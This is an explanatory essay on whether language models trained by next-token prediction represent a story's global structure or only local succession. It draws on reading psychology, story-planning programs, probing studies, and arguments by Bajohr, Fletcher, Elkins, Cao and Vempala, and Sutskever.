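# Do Language Models Represent the Structure of a Whole Story, or Only What Tends to Come Next?

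## Next-token prediction, narrative structure and what a plan would be

A language model is a program that takes a stretch of text and computes the probability that each word or word piece in its vocabulary comes next. Chatbots such as Claude and ChatGPT run on language models. They write one piece at a time, and people use them for letters, computer code, short stories and novels. Some properties of a story belong to it as a whole. Fortunes rise and fall over its length, early events cause later ones, and the ending resolves what the opening set up. In its basic form, training scores a model on its prediction of each next piece, never on a whole story. Researchers disagree about whether such training leads a model to represent the structure of the whole or only teaches it which passages tend to follow which.

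### Next-token training

The pieces are tokens. A common word usually makes one token and a rare word several. Before training, a model's parameters, the billions of adjustable numbers that fix how it computes, are random, and its predictions are worthless. The training program then runs the model over trillions of tokens of existing text. At each position the model gives a probability to every possible next token, and the program compares this with the token that the text really has. For a text of n tokens, x₁ to xₙ, training tries to lower the loss

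L = −[log p(x₁) + log p(x₂ | x₁) + … + log p(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)]

where each p is the probability that the model gave to the true token, given everything before it. A true token to which the model gave a probability of one half adds about 0.69 to the loss. One to which it gave one in a hundred adds about 4.6. The program shifts every parameter slightly in the direction that would have made the loss smaller, and repeats this an enormous number of times. During this training the model always has the true preceding text in front of it and never its own earlier output, an arrangement that engineers call teacher forcing.

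Each term in the formula is conditioned on all the earlier tokens, back to x₁, so the formula doesn't confine a model to the last few sentences. It also has no term for arcs or endings. Developers usually add post-training, in which a model learns from ratings of complete answers, but most of what it has learned about how stories go comes from next-token training.

### How a transformer computes one token

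Nearly all current language models are transformers, a design that Google researchers published in 2017. A transformer first replaces each token with a vector, a list that can be thousands of numbers long. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, dozens in a large model, and each layer adds something to every vector. The numbers computed along the way are called the model's activations.

Information moves between tokens only in the attention step of each layer. The layer computes a query, a key and a value vector from the vector at each position. To update the current token, it scores every token so far by q·kᵢ/√d, where q is the current token's query, kᵢ is the key of token i, and d is the number of dimensions in a key. It turns the scores into weights that sum to one, averages the values using those weights, and adds the result to the current vector. A token whose key matches the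 query well therefore contributes a lot, whether it is one word back or five thousand. Each layer makes many such comparisons in parallel, with different learned queries and keys. A feed-forward network then transforms the vector at each position separately.

After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the current position into a probability for every token in the vocabulary. The program samples one token, appends it to the text and repeats the process. Later tokens never change the results for earlier ones, so the program can store the old keys and values in a key-value cache instead of recomputing them. A plan that lasted beyond a single token without appearing in the text would have to be in this cache.

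### Local and global structure in a story of seven sentences

Here is a complete story, invented for the purpose.

1. On the morning he sailed, Marta's father stopped the kitchen clock and told her that nobody but he was to start it again.
2. The winter was long, and the herring did not come.
3. Without herring there was no money, so her mother took in washing.
4. The washing steamed up the windows, and Marta drew boats on the glass.
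5. In March a man from the harbour office came up the path, took off his hat and spoke to her mother in a low voice.
6. Her mother thanked him, shut the door and went back to the washing.
7. That night Marta woke in the dark and heard the kitchen clock ticking.

Most of the connections between sentences are local. The missing herring explain the missing money, the washing produces the steam, and a woman who has just heard a visitor out may well thank him and shut the door. A reader who saw only the sentence before each of these could guess roughly what would happen, if not the exact words. The visitor's arrival is harder to predict from a girl drawing on a window, but once he is on the path, the hat and the low voice are expected, because they are common in scenes of bad news.

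The last sentence is different because its force comes entirely from the opening. It follows naturally from the sentence just before it, since children wake at night and kitchens have clocks. But a reader who missed the first sentence could not infer that either the father is home or the mother has learned that he never will be and has started the clock herself. If the father had wound the clock that morning instead of stopping it, each later sentence would still follow from the one before, but the ending would be only a noise in the night. The last sentence is acceptable because of local succession, the regularities that link a passage to the one just before it, but it works as an ending because of global structure.

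A reader who remembers the father's order and expects only that the story will stay consistent should find the ticking less likely than a reader who has forgotten the order. This ending requires the reader to remember distant text, but remembering it isn't the same as understanding where the story is going.

### The same dispute about human readers

Psychologists have debated the roles of local and global structure in human reading since the 1970s. In *Toward a Model of Text Comprehension and Production*, Kintsch and van Dijk (1978) broke the meaning of a text into propositions, small units such as "the father stops the clock", and described how they are organized at two levels. The microstructure links propositions to one another, mainly through a shared person or thing. The macrostructure is the gist, which a reader reaches by deleting details that nothing later depends on, replacing several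 particulars with a general term, and replacing small acts with the larger act they make up. In this account, local links are not enough to make a text coherent: "There must be a global constraint that establishes a meaningful whole".

The reader in their model can take in only a few propositions at a time. He keeps a handful of them in a short-term buffer and checks whether the new ones share anything with those. If they do, he reads on. If they don't, he searches his memory of the earlier text, which takes effort, and if that fails he has to infer a missing link. A transformer doesn't have this limit, since attention reaches every earlier token in the text it is processing. It can always access the father's order, but whether it uses that information is an open question.

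The term "situation model" came five years later. Van Dijk and Kintsch's 1983 definition, which Gernsbacher quotes, describes it as a reader's representation of the events, actions and persons that a text is about, as distinct from its wording. *Discourse updating* (Richter and Singer, 2017) gives evidence for it. People read in a story that the bear was older than the hawk and the hawk older than the wolf. Afterwards they confirm that the bear was older than the wolf faster and more accurately than they confirm the sentences they read. If they relied on memory of the sentences, the result would be the opposite. A mental line-up of the animals by age explains it, because the bear and the wolf stand furthest apart.

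Researchers disagree about how much of this building readers do in ordinary reading. Under McKoon and Ratcliff's (1992) minimalist hypothesis, readers automatically make only the inferences that rest on easily available information and those they need to connect a statement with its neighbours. They make more ambitious inferences only when they have a special purpose, and these build on the automatic ones. Graesser, Singer and Trabasso (1994), in *Constructing inferences during narrative text comprehension*, argued instead that readers search for meaning, seek both local and global coherence, and look for reasons why the text mentions what it does.

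The two camps are less opposed than their names suggest. *Minimalism versus constructionism*, a reply to McKoon and Ratcliff, objects that local coherence itself often depends on the richer processes. A pronoun example from Kintsch and Rawson's *Comprehension* supports this: "Scott stood watching while Henry fell down some stairs. He ran for a doctor." The link from "he" to Scott only reaches back one sentence, but to make it, a reader has to recognize that a man who has just fallen downstairs is in no state to run. Good local prediction can therefore require a model of the situation, so evidence that a reader or a program has such a model doesn't by itself show that it represents the whole text.

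The best-known test of distant coherence is Albrecht and O'Brien's 1993 study. Participants read about a woman named Mary, described as either a vegetarian or a lover of junk food, and later read that she ordered a cheeseburger. They took longer to read that sentence if Mary was a vegetarian. *Mary, the Cheeseburger-Eating Vegetarian* (De Langis, Öncel and colleagues, 2026), which adapts materials from this line of research for language models, stresses that readers notice the contradiction at once even when the surrounding sentences fit together. This counts against any theory that readers consult distant text only after nearby sentences fail to fit together.

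The delay is small but easy to measure. *Learning from texts* (Beker, Jolles and colleagues, 2016) used a version of the method with 27 students in Leiden, who read about invented topics. In one text, an animal called the "rulver" has brown fur but is then described as hard to spot in white snow. In the consistent version, its fur is white. Across all 30 topics, the students took an average of 2,904 milliseconds to read a sentence when it clashed with the text before it, and 2,619 when it was consistent. If a separate, earlier text had explained the clash, for instance by mentioning that the rulver's fur turns white in winter, the average was 2,685, which did not differ significantly from the average for consistent texts.

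What the slowdown reveals about the reader's grasp of the *whole* is less clear. In Albrecht and O'Brien's experiments, as Richter and Singer report, readers slowed down even when the text had made clear that Mary was a *former* vegetarian. Someone who consulted an up-to-date picture of Mary would have no reason to hesitate. The usual explanation is resonance: the word "cheeseburger" passively stirs up whatever in memory resembles it, outdated facts included. On this account, distant text affects reading through something close to a similarity search, which is also a fair rough description of attention in a transformer. (The picture can be brought up to date. When the text gave a cause, that Mary's doctor had advised her to eat meat, the delay disappeared in a later study.)

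Memory for stories gives better evidence that people represent the structure of a whole story. Riedl and Young (2014), in *Narrative Planning*, cite Trabasso and Sperry's 1985 finding that people's recall of an event is related to its place on the causal chain leading to the story's outcome. But people recall a story after finishing it, so the result doesn't show whether they represented that chain halfway through, before the outcome, when a writer would need it.

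### What a written-out plan looks like

Some earlier story programs show what it means to have a plan, because anyone can print their plans and read them. James Meehan's TALE-SPIN, from 1976, is the famous counterexample. It made up fables by simulating a small world in which Joe Bear, if hungry, tried to get something to eat, and the story was whatever happened next. The characters had goals, but Dehn's *Story Generation After TALE-SPIN* (1981) pointed out that the program simulated a world and not the mind of an author. Dehn was developing a program, AUTHOR, that would pursue a storyteller's goals instead. Riedl and Young's planner starts from an outcome that a human author supplies, such as the princess being locked in the tower and the king being dead, and works backwards. It picks a condition that nothing in the plan yet brings about, such as the king's death, adds an action that would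 bring it about, records the causal link, and then treats whatever the new action requires as further conditions to meet. It stops when every condition is met and no action can undo a link that another action depends on. An ordinary planner may solve this problem by having the princess kill the king and then lock herself in the tower, which is logically valid but would baffle readers. Riedl and Young therefore also require that the characters' deliberate actions serve goals that the story gives them reason to adopt. In a believable plan for the same outcome, the princess falls in love with a knight and refuses the king's proposal, so the king locks her up and the knight kills him.

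If a language model has anything like such a list of steps and causal links, training produced it as a pattern in the model's activations. Researchers have to find that pattern because no one wrote it into the model.

### Tracking, anticipating and shaping

Arguments about whether models "plan" or "understand" a story often merge three claims. The story of the clock shows how they differ. Suppose a model is writing it and has reached the man from the harbour office. The model *tracks* the story if its activations at this point still carry the information that the clock is stopped, and on whose orders. It *anticipates* if they also carry information about what is coming, such as that the clock will start. It *shapes* the text towards an end if it wrote earlier sentences as it did because it already represented an ending. That ending would then explain, for example, why the father touched the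 clock at all, or why no one mentions it all winter.

A system can do one of these without the next. TALE-SPIN tracked exactly who was hungry and where, but it did not represent how the fable as a whole would end. Similarly, human readers infer the causes of earlier events more reliably than they predict consequences, though they can make such predictions under the right conditions. Kintsch and Rawson report that people who read about gathering clouds and then a downpour readily infer that the clouds brought the rain, but people who have read only about the clouds do not necessarily infer that it will rain.

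Anticipating an ending and shaping the story toward it are harder to tell apart in a language model than in a reader. A reader who guesses the murderer on page 50 doesn't change page 51, but a model's predictions become the text. If the model has learned that stories like this one end badly, it gives gloomy sentences more probability, and the story darkens and ends badly, even though the model may never have represented a particular ending. The model is shaping the story toward a specific ending only if representing a different one would have changed the sentences before it. Researchers call this latent planning when the ending is represented in the model's activations rather than in a written outline.

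A well-formed story also doesn't prove that its writer planned the ending. *Narrative Theory-Driven LLM Methods for Automatic Story Generation and Understanding* (Liu, Joshi and Dawson, 2026) describes a program that the linguist Joseph Grimes developed around 1960. The program drew at random from the 31 plot functions that Vladimir Propp had found in Russian folktales ("the hero leaves home", "the villain is defeated"), put them in Propp's order and filled in prepared sentences. The tales had a beginning and an end in the right places because the template did. A language model that has learned many templates could produce well-formed stories in much the same way.

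Representations also differ in their horizon, which is how far ahead of the current token their content lies. That content could be the next word, the end of a line of verse or the last chapter of a novel. Evidence that a model represents content at a short horizon isn't enough to show that it does so at a long one.

### Probes and interventions

Most tests of these claims on activations use one of two methods. The first is a probe, which is a small classifier. Researchers run a model over many texts, record the activation vector h at a chosen layer and token, and label each text with the fact of interest, such as whether the clock is stopped. They then fit weights w and a constant b so that σ(w·h + b), a number between 0 and 1, is high when the fact holds and low when it does not. If the classifier also succeeds on texts not used in the fitting, the activations contain the information in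 a form that a simple calculation can extract.

De Langis and colleagues probed open models with 25 pairs of stories, each pair identical except for a passage that made a later sentence either coherent or contradictory. At the end of that sentence, the probes distinguished the two versions with about 80 percent accuracy. By the end of the story, accuracy for the smaller models had fallen to between 50 and 60 percent, where chance is 50. The researchers also asked the models to rate each story's coherence out of 7. Qwen2.5 7B, a small model, gave the coherent stories 6.63 on average and the contradictory ones 6.61. The much larger Llama 3.1 70B rated them further apart, at 6.47 and 4.61.

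In the small model, then, information that a probe could read had almost no influence on the verdict. But all the models gave the critical sentence a lower probability when it contradicted the story, so the earlier passage did affect prediction at that point. A claim that a model uses some information therefore always needs to specify what the model uses it for. De Langis and colleagues suggest that the drop at the end of the story may have occurred because the information decayed, or because it stayed at the critical sentence, where it was still available through attention. A probe at the last token would miss the information in either case, so it can't distinguish between these explanations.

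A probe for *anticipation* tries to predict a story's ending from the model's activations halfway through. It may only be detecting the mood so far, because the first half of a sad story usually sounds sad. A fair test compares its predictions with predictions made from the text up to that point.

A probe shows only that information is present, so researchers use interventions to test whether that information affects the model's output. They change the activations while the model runs and compare the resulting text with what it writes without the change. They may delete a component, add a vector that represents some property, or copy activations from a run on one text into a run on another. In the clock example, one could record activations from the version in which the father winds the clock, insert them into a run on the version in which he stops it, and see whether the model then writes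 as if the clock had ticked all winter. If it does so consistently, that is evidence that those activations carry the fact and that later text depends on them.

Interventions can also mislead. A large enough change pushes activations to values that never occur in normal use, and the resulting damage may look like a meaningful effect. If an intervention has no effect, the model may hold a second copy of the same information elsewhere. To support the claim that a model shapes its text towards an ending, changing its representation of the ending must change both the ending and the sentences that lead up to it.

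## The view that models learn only which passages follow which

According to one view, a language model learns only which words, sentences and scenes tend to follow which, and any order readers find in a whole story is a by-product of many good links between one passage and the next. Literary scholars have made most of the arguments for this view. *Beyond Generative Artificial Intelligence*, a 2024 roadmap for research on language generation, also takes this position, claiming that models have no overview of a narrative and cannot represent cause and effect between its events.

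### Shannon's approximations to English

The simplest model of succession picks each symbol according to fixed probabilities that depend only on the symbol just before it. Mathematicians had already studied such processes, known as Markov chains, extensively when Claude Shannon of Bell Labs used them to describe sources of messages. To show how close such a process can come to a real language, Shannon (1948), in *A Mathematical Theory of Communication*, made samples of English that took account of more and more of the preceding text. Letters drawn independently, at their usual frequencies, gave "OCRO HLI RGWR". When each letter depended on the two before it, he got "DEMONSTURES OF THE REPTAGIN", which at least sounds like English. Then he moved to words. In his last sample, each word depended only on the word before it:

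p(xₖ₊₁ | x₁, …, xₖ) = p(xₖ₊₁ | xₖ)

Shannon generated text without a table of probabilities. He opened a book at random and wrote down a word, turned to another page, read until he met the same word again, and wrote down the word that came after it. He then repeated the process with the new word. The result contains the phrase "attack on an English writer that the character of this". Shannon noticed that his samples were coherent over about twice the range he had used to make them. Four words in a row usually fit into some ordinary sentence, but the passage as a whole has no topic.

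Using more of the preceding text would help such a model only up to a point. Suppose it used the whole preceding page, and the father's order in the story of the clock came two pages back. The model would give the ticking the same probability whether the father had stopped the clock or wound it, because its input would be the same. A transformer, by contrast, takes the entire text so far as input, and De Langis and colleagues showed with contradictory stories that it makes some use of the earlier parts.

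A transformer can also give sensible probabilities after a sentence that nobody has written before, since it computes them from vectors. Shannon's method can only repeat transitions that occur in the book. With a vocabulary of 50,000 words there are about 6 × 10¹⁸ possible runs of four words, so most longer contexts appear in no collection of text, and counting can't provide probabilities for what follows them.

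Simple counts may still explain much of a language model's behavior. *Understanding Transformers via N-gram Statistics* (2024) compares a transformer's top prediction at each point in simple children's stories with the predictions of rules based on at most the last seven tokens. In one story, the opening phrase "upon a time" occurs more than a million times in the data. Ten tokens later, at the first syllable of "rhinoceros", the matching rule is based on only 41 cases.

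The defensible version of this view is that a model uses everything it has read only to predict what comes next, and that nothing in its activations represents the story as a whole. It can't be defended as the claim that a transformer is Shannon's process with a longer memory. Shannon gave a reason to take the view seriously. In *Prediction and Entropy of Printed English* (1951), he estimated the redundancy of English, roughly the share of a text determined by the statistics of the language, at about 75 percent. He thought the figure might be higher if one counted structure that extends over paragraphs and chapters, but warned that the statistics become erratic at such lengths and depend more on the type of text. A novel of a hundred thousand words has only one ending, so novels provide far fewer examples of endings than of next words.

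### Cohesion and coherence

Hannes Bajohr, a literary scholar at Berkeley who also writes fiction with language models, provides two useful terms for this view in *Cohesion Without Coherence* (2024). "Cohesion" refers to the links between the elements of a text in sound, spelling, vocabulary and grammar, and "coherence" refers to the context of meaning they share. Every actual text has some of both. He argues that the causal "therefore" is usually what makes a series of events into a narrative, whereas "and" only adds one event to another. He cites a rule from the creators of *South Park* that "therefore" or "but" should fit between two scenes, and that the writer is in trouble if "and then" fits instead.

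Bajohr argues that a model has only correlations to work with. It can chain "ands" together so skilfully that they look like "therefores", which he calls surface narration.

Bajohr's evidence is *(Berlin, Miami)*, a novel that appeared in 2023. To make it, he fine-tuned GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, by continuing its training on four recent German novels about digital life. He then arranged the model's output into a book. The chapter he analyses involves two beings or objects called the Jawling and the Pondhead. The narrator raises the mystery of "what had happened to my father", and the father later takes the narrator up some stairs to look out over a city. Bajohr thinks some of the sentences could compete with those of contemporary literature. But it never becomes clear why the father and narrator make the trip, the time of the action keeps shifting, and the Jawling, which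 the father is holding firmly, is suddenly in the narrator's fist.

The Jawling's jump from one hand to the other is a failure to track the story, which is a more basic fault than lacking an overall structure. A better model might avoid this error and still not represent where the chapter is going. GPT-J was also small even for its time. Bajohr tried a considerably larger model, GPT-NeoX, and could hardly tell its output from GPT-J's, but both are far behind the models of 2026. The novels he chose are also playful and self-reflexive, which might explain the loose plot. Fine-tuning the same model on detective stories would help show whether next-token training is to blame.

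Bajohr also acknowledges that readers supply coherence themselves. For an earlier book he put sentences from a canon of novels into alphabetical order, and a run of unrelated sentences beginning with "Then" and "Thereafter" sounded for a moment like a story. He ends his essay unsure whether he would have judged the Jawling chapter the same way if he hadn't known where it came from. This doubt weakens his verdict, but it doesn't support the opposing view either, because a reader who finds a plot in a model's story may have supplied it.

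Bajohr has held both views since. The summary of his talk *The Latent Space of Meaning and the Novel* describes the fine-tuned model's narratives as unified in style but with little causal depth, held together by a "weak force" of association. In *Surface Reading LLMs*, Bajohr (2025) puts more emphasis on the surface itself, and argues that these models matter socially because they produce text that readers cannot distinguish from human writing.

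### Fletcher's argument from hardware

Bajohr bases the premise that machines process only correlations on the work of the computer scientist Judea Pearl and of Angus Fletcher, a professor of story science at Ohio State University. Fletcher published what he calls a logical proof in the journal *Narrative* in January 2021, and retold it for a general audience in Nautilus as *Why Computers Will Never Write Good Novels*. He argues that literature depends on causal reasoning. In his account, neurons pass signals in only one direction, so when neuron A connects to neuron Z, the circuit A → Z is the brain thinking that A causes Z. A computer's arithmetic logic unit, the part of the chip that does sums and logical comparisons, has only the operations AND, OR and NOT. These yield equations, and A = Z means the same as Z = A. A computer can therefore detect that people who buy toothpaste also buy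 toothbrushes, he says, but it can't work out that they buy both because they want clean teeth. Fletcher concludes that no computer will ever write a short story.

Bajohr accepts the importance of causes but thinks that Fletcher reduces literature to narration and treats temporal sequence as if it were cause and effect. The premises about hardware are in much worse shape. William Benzon went through them on his blog, New Savanna (2022). Signals in a logic unit also travel one way, from the inputs to the output. One-way order is not causation in any case, since night always follows day and day does not cause it. Nor does a representation have to resemble what it represents. The nursery rhyme about the house that Jack built connects a farmer sowing corn, through a cock, a priest and a cow, to some malt, and Benzon sees no reason to believe that the brain stores this as eleven neurons in a row.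 What the signals in a chip represent depends on the software, and the same gates can simulate light or the folding of a protein. (Benzon also doubts that computers will ever handle narrative as fluently as people do. He just doesn't blame the chip.)

Riedl and Young's planner is a counterexample. It runs on ordinary chips and stores causal links that have a direction, so the knight's attack causes the king's death and not the reverse. Fletcher considers a similar case, Pearl's calculus for causal reasoning, and answers that the calculus works but that human brains have to perform some of its core functions. People do usually supply the causal assumptions, just as they wrote the planner's list of possible actions, but a computer can still store that knowledge and reason with it.

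Language models don't work with equations between events either. They compute conditional probabilities, and these are not symmetrical. If every fire produces smoke but only half of all smoke comes from fires, then p(smoke | fire) is 1 and p(fire | smoke) is 0.5. There is a real problem close by, however. The probability of finding both together can be written in either order:

p(fire) · p(smoke | fire) = p(smoke) · p(fire | smoke)

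We cannot tell from how often fire and smoke occur together alone which causes the other, and the slogan that correlation is not causation is right about this. But a language model trains on sentences, and people write that the curtains caught fire *and so* the room filled with smoke, so the training data includes the direction of causation. Experiments are needed to find out whether models learn to use this information.

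Fletcher has maintained his position. In *From the Page*, which excerpts his book *Primal Intelligence*, Fletcher (2025) says narrative thought comes from mechanical parts of the animal neuron that no engineer could ever reproduce with transistors. In *Ohio State's Angus Fletcher*, an interview in Ohio State Alumni Magazine, he adds that AI can't make plans because it can't think in narratives, and that giving it a model of the world wouldn't remove this limit.

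### Two tests of causal order

Wang and Kreminski (2025) tested something close to that last claim in *Can LLMs Generate Good Stories?* They gave language models problems from the literature on story planners. The model received the characters, places, permitted actions, starting situation and required outcome, and had to write a sequence of actions. In one problem, a secret agent must collect the right objects to get past the guards and kill a mastermind. A separate program then checked whether each action was possible after the earlier ones and whether the sequence reached the required outcome.

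Models of GPT-4's class could solve small problems of this kind. They had more trouble when every deliberate action also had to serve a goal the character had reason to hold, or when different characters' plans had to conflict. Those problems required models that had learned to reason through reinforcement learning, which is now a normal part of training. A sound plan is a chain of "therefores", so language models can produce causal order. The experiment does not show whether they do so in ordinary storytelling, though. The models were given the rules and wrote the plan out, and a model that writes prose without an outline may have no such plan, even internally.

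*Failure Modes of LLMs for Causal Reasoning on Narratives* (2024), by Yamin, Gupta and colleagues, gives the succession view better support. They had models turn known chains of causes into about 2,500 short narratives, then asked models, chiefly GPT-4o, whether one event in a narrative had caused another. Some narratives mentioned causes before effects. Others mentioned effects first, as in one where a charity fundraiser was possible because of a wine tasting, which someone had organized because of an art exhibition. Human readers reconstructed the right chain for 98 percent of a sample. GPT-4o did very well on the forward narratives, but on the reversed ones it often took whichever event came first in the text for the cause, treating Bajohr's "and" as a "therefore". Telling the model to reason step by step didn't help much.

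When the researchers instead asked the model to write out the whole causal graph, and then read the answers off the graph themselves, the answers were as accurate for reversed narratives as for forward ones. The improvement disappeared when they gave the model the narrative again along with its own graph. The model could evidently recover the direction of the causes from the text, but used a shortcut when asked directly. GPT-4o is now an old model and its error rate is out of date, but this result is still evidence against inferring from a wrong answer that a model has no representation of the causes.

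### Elkins on what fiction demands

Katherine Elkins, a literary scholar at Kenyon College, co-wrote a response in *Narrative* to Fletcher's article (Chun and Elkins, 2022). In 2026 she argued that fiction is unusually hard for AI systems to write. She notes that AI developers have taken serious legal risks to train on modern books, and that training data strongly shapes what models write, yet the models still struggle to produce long fiction that makes readers care what happens next. She looks for the explanation in what fiction requires of a writer.

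It requires, first, what she calls narrative causation, which means that events have to surprise when they happen and seem inevitable afterwards. Her example is *Pride and Prejudice*, and a turn near the end shows the pattern. Lady Catherine de Bourgh visits Elizabeth Bennet to forbid her to marry Mr Darcy, and Elizabeth refuses to promise that she won't. Lady Catherine complains of this to Darcy, who concludes that he may have a chance after all and proposes again, so the visit meant to prevent the marriage brings it about. Few readers see this coming, but by then Austen has shown throughout the novel how Lady Catherine gives orders, how Elizabeth receives them, and why Darcy would trust Elizabeth to be blunt if she had decided against him.

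A model that writes one token after another fixes each sentence before the later ones exist. Sampling an improbable continuation can produce a surprise, but one that nothing earlier in the story has prepared for, while sampling a probable one can produce a smooth progression that the reader sees coming. Elkins thinks combining surprise with smooth progression is difficult for a model in practice, whereas Fletcher would consider it impossible. It may also be easier than it looks, because what surprises a reader need not be improbable to the model. A model trained on thousands of detective stories could assign a high probability to the quiet nephew's guilt from the first chapter, and write accordingly, while its readers suspect the butler. Elkins suggests that systems might generate several continuations and judge each in retrospect, but she reports that she and her colleagues have so far succeeded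 only when a person guided the model through repeated drafts.

In fiction, the importance of earlier details also keeps changing as the story goes on. In Shannon's theory, a word with probability p carries −log₂ p bits of information, so after "The cat sat on the", the word "mat" carries few bits and "dragon" carries many. Elkins points out that this measure is a poor guide to what matters in a novel. A barometer in one of Flaubert's rooms is a surprising detail, but it has no effect on the plot. When an unsurprising dinner guest in a mystery turns out to be the murderer, the earlier dinner scene becomes full of evidence about motive and opportunity, although its words have not changed.

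Elkins is only partly right that transformers are badly suited to such revaluation because they cannot revise their attention weights after later revelations. A transformer computes new weights over the earlier text for each new token, so the sentence in which the detective names the guest can draw heavily on the dinner even if no sentence in between did. Only the stored keys and values for the dinner stay fixed, and the model computed those before it reached the murder. It is less clear whether this is a serious handicap. Elkins cites benchmarks on which models did badly at combining evidence from distant parts of a novel, but her own early experiments were more encouraging. Models that she and her colleagues fine-tuned on single authors seemed to learn which kinds of detail mattered, such as that Faulkner's streams of consciousness reveal motives, though only over short excerpts.

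Elkins's remaining argument is about emotion. Since 2018 she and Jon Chun have charted hundreds of novels by scoring the sentiment of successive passages and smoothing the scores into a curve. Even novels with little plot show strong rises and falls. In Virginia Woolf's *To the Lighthouse* the peaks and valleys belong to different characters, so Elkins thinks the emotional arc is more fundamental than any one character's story. To produce such an arc, a writer has to coordinate feeling across words, sentences, scenes and the whole book, so that the words get darker and the rhythm tighter long before a climax. Elkins argues that transformers keep sentences and scenes consistent but don't look far enough ahead to do this.

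She supports the point with reviews of *Death of an Author*, a largely machine-written novella that Stephen Marche published in 2023. Those reviews are weak evidence about models three years newer. Another problem is measurement, because smoothing makes almost any series of scores rise and fall, so a curve alone doesn't show coordination. One would have to show that the wording of early scenes prepares for a later turn.

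Elkins makes concessions that Fletcher does not. She accepts that models plan rhymes before they write the line that leads to them, so they can in principle look ahead. She allows that when a model seems unable to do something, the cause may be the prompt, and the experiment with causal graphs bears this out. She also sees no reason to assume that models will remain unable to write stories that move people.

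### What would count against each claim

In these arguments, it is easy to confuse what models represent with what they write. Fletcher's argument is about representation. He holds that a computer cannot contain the thought that A causes Z. Story planners already refute this for computers in general. For language models, researchers could test it by changing the activations that represent a cause and, separately, those that represent its effect. If changing the first made the model write a different effect, but changing the second left its account of the cause the same, the model would be treating the link as more than an association.

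Bajohr infers what all such models lack from what one model wrote. His claim about the writing could be tested blind, as his own doubts suggest. Readers who don't know which stories come from models could mark, for each event, the earlier events it needs to make sense. If long chains of such events were as common in the models' stories as in comparable human ones, "surface narration" would no longer describe the models' stories. His claim about representation could still be true, because a model might reproduce plots it had learned as templates. That claim would be false if changing a model's representation of an ending also changed the sentences it wrote leading up to that ending.

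Elkins's claims are mostly about writing, and readers could overturn them by reporting surprise at a turn in a long story and then pointing to the details that had prepared for it, about as often as they do with good human fiction. But if a program had produced fifty versions and kept the best, or a person had steered the drafts, the whole procedure would have met her demands, and the story would not show whether the model had anything like the ending in its activations when it wrote the first page. Only her account of revaluation depends directly on what happens inside a transformer. To test it, researchers could stop a model from attending to the dinner scene after the murder and see whether it can no longer name the guest. If so, the model would have been going back to an innocuous passage and using it in a new way.

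## The view that good prediction requires the structure of the whole

Supporters of the opposing view, mostly computer scientists, hold that a model can predict the next word of a story well only if it represents what kind of story it is and where the story is heading. They accept that training scores a model one token at a time, but argue that together these scores test the model on the whole text.

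### The chain rule

The probability of a text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given everything before it:

p(x₁, …, xₙ) = p(x₁) · p(x₂ | x₁) · … · p(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

This identity is the chain rule of probability, and it holds exactly for texts of any length. The training loss L is the negative logarithm of this product, −log p(x₁, …, xₙ), and it needs no separate term for arcs or endings. A model can lower its total loss on a set of stories only by raising the probability it assigns to those stories as wholes.

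Cao and Vempala (2025), in *Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction*, set out what follows for the best possible model. If p is the distribution that real texts come from and q is the model's, the average loss on a text is

H(p) + D(p‖q)

The first term is the entropy of real texts, which no model can change. The second, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the model's probabilities for whole texts are from the true ones, and is zero only when they are all exactly right. A perfect predictor would therefore reproduce every regularity in its training stories, including those that connect the first page with the last. If a third of the fathers lost at sea in those stories came home, a third of the fathers lost at sea in its own stories would too. It would also write dull endings as often as the training stories do, because the divergence measures how well the model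 matches those stories, not how good its fiction is.

### What "perfect" hides

Real models are not perfect, and a model can have a small average error while making large errors about endings. Suppose that half the novels of some kind end well and half end badly, and that the earlier chapters always reveal which. Ignoring those clues adds one bit to a model's total loss on each novel. In a novel of 100,000 tokens, that is 0.00001 bits per token, far too little to notice in the average loss.

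Errors also accumulate when a model writes at length. *Calibration, Entropy Rates, and Memory in Language Models* (2019) showed that small errors per word can make long generated texts more and more unpredictable. *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* (2025) reported that uncertainty per token stays level throughout human texts but rises as models generate text. Uncertainty rose about as fast in larger models as in smaller ones, for both encyclopedia articles and stories written from prompts.

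Next-token probabilities also determine the probability of each ending, but don't make it easy to compute. *Semantic Probabilistic Control of Language Models* (2025) gives the example of a text that ends in the word "love". Finding the probability of that ending requires adding up the probabilities of all texts of the right length that end in that word. With a vocabulary of 50,000 and a length of only 20 tokens, there are about 10⁸⁹ such texts. A model can produce these endings at the right rate, one token at a time, without that probability appearing anywhere in its activations. So the chain rule, which describes what a perfect model would write, doesn't establish what the model would represent while writing.

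Predicting some next tokens may require more computation than any model can do. Cao and Vempala's example is a text that begins "The prime factors of 49990139543 are". Someone who chooses the primes first and then multiplies them can write this sentence easily. A model that predicts the text from left to right must factor the number, which is believed to be infeasible for large enough numbers. Mystery novelists have a similar advantage over their readers, since they can choose the murderer before planting the clues.

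Cao and Vempala also prove a guarantee that does not require perfection. It applies to recurrent neural networks, an older design that carries a fixed-size set of numbers forward from token to token. The proof uses a tester, a small program that reads a human text up to some point, reads the next k tokens, and classifies them as coming from the original or from the model. For example, it might flag any continuation in which a stopped clock ticks. If the tester flags the model's continuations more often than the real ones, by a margin α, then making the flagged continuations less likely lowers the model's loss per token by at least α²/4k. So if a slightly larger network could not lower the loss by much, no small tester can reliably distinguish the model's continuations from the real ones, and this holds even for testers that nobody has built or thought of.

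The size of the network in this proof does not depend on the length of the document, but its running time can grow exponentially with k. The proof also assumes that training finds the best network of a given size, which real training sometimes fails to do even on simple path-finding puzzles. The tester always starts from a passage of human text, so for the guarantee to cover a story written entirely by the model, k would have to be the length of the story.

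### The name on the last page

The best-known argument for this view comes from Ilya Sutskever, then chief scientist of OpenAI. He made it in a conversation with Jensen Huang, the head of NVIDIA, the day after the launch of GPT-4 (*AI Opener*, 2023). He asks Huang to imagine a detective novel with a complicated plot (*OpenAI Chief Scientist Dr Ilya Sutskever*, 2023). On the last page, the detective gathers everyone together and is about to name the criminal, and the model has to predict the next word. Sutskever argues that predicting that word more accurately requires a better understanding of the book. More generally, he calls text "a projection of the world" and says that a network that predicts it accurately learns a representation of the process that produced it, including people's hopes and motivations.

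The words just before the culprit's name do little to predict it, because any suspect's name would fit the sentence. A model that gives six suspects equal probability has a loss of log₂ 6, or about 2.6 bits, on the name. If it gives the culprit a probability of 0.9, the loss is only 0.15 bits. Training therefore rewards a model for solving the mystery, but only at one token in perhaps a hundred thousand. A model can also lower this loss without following the plot. It may have seen the book or a review of it during training, or it may have learned that the culprit is rarely the first person the police arrest.

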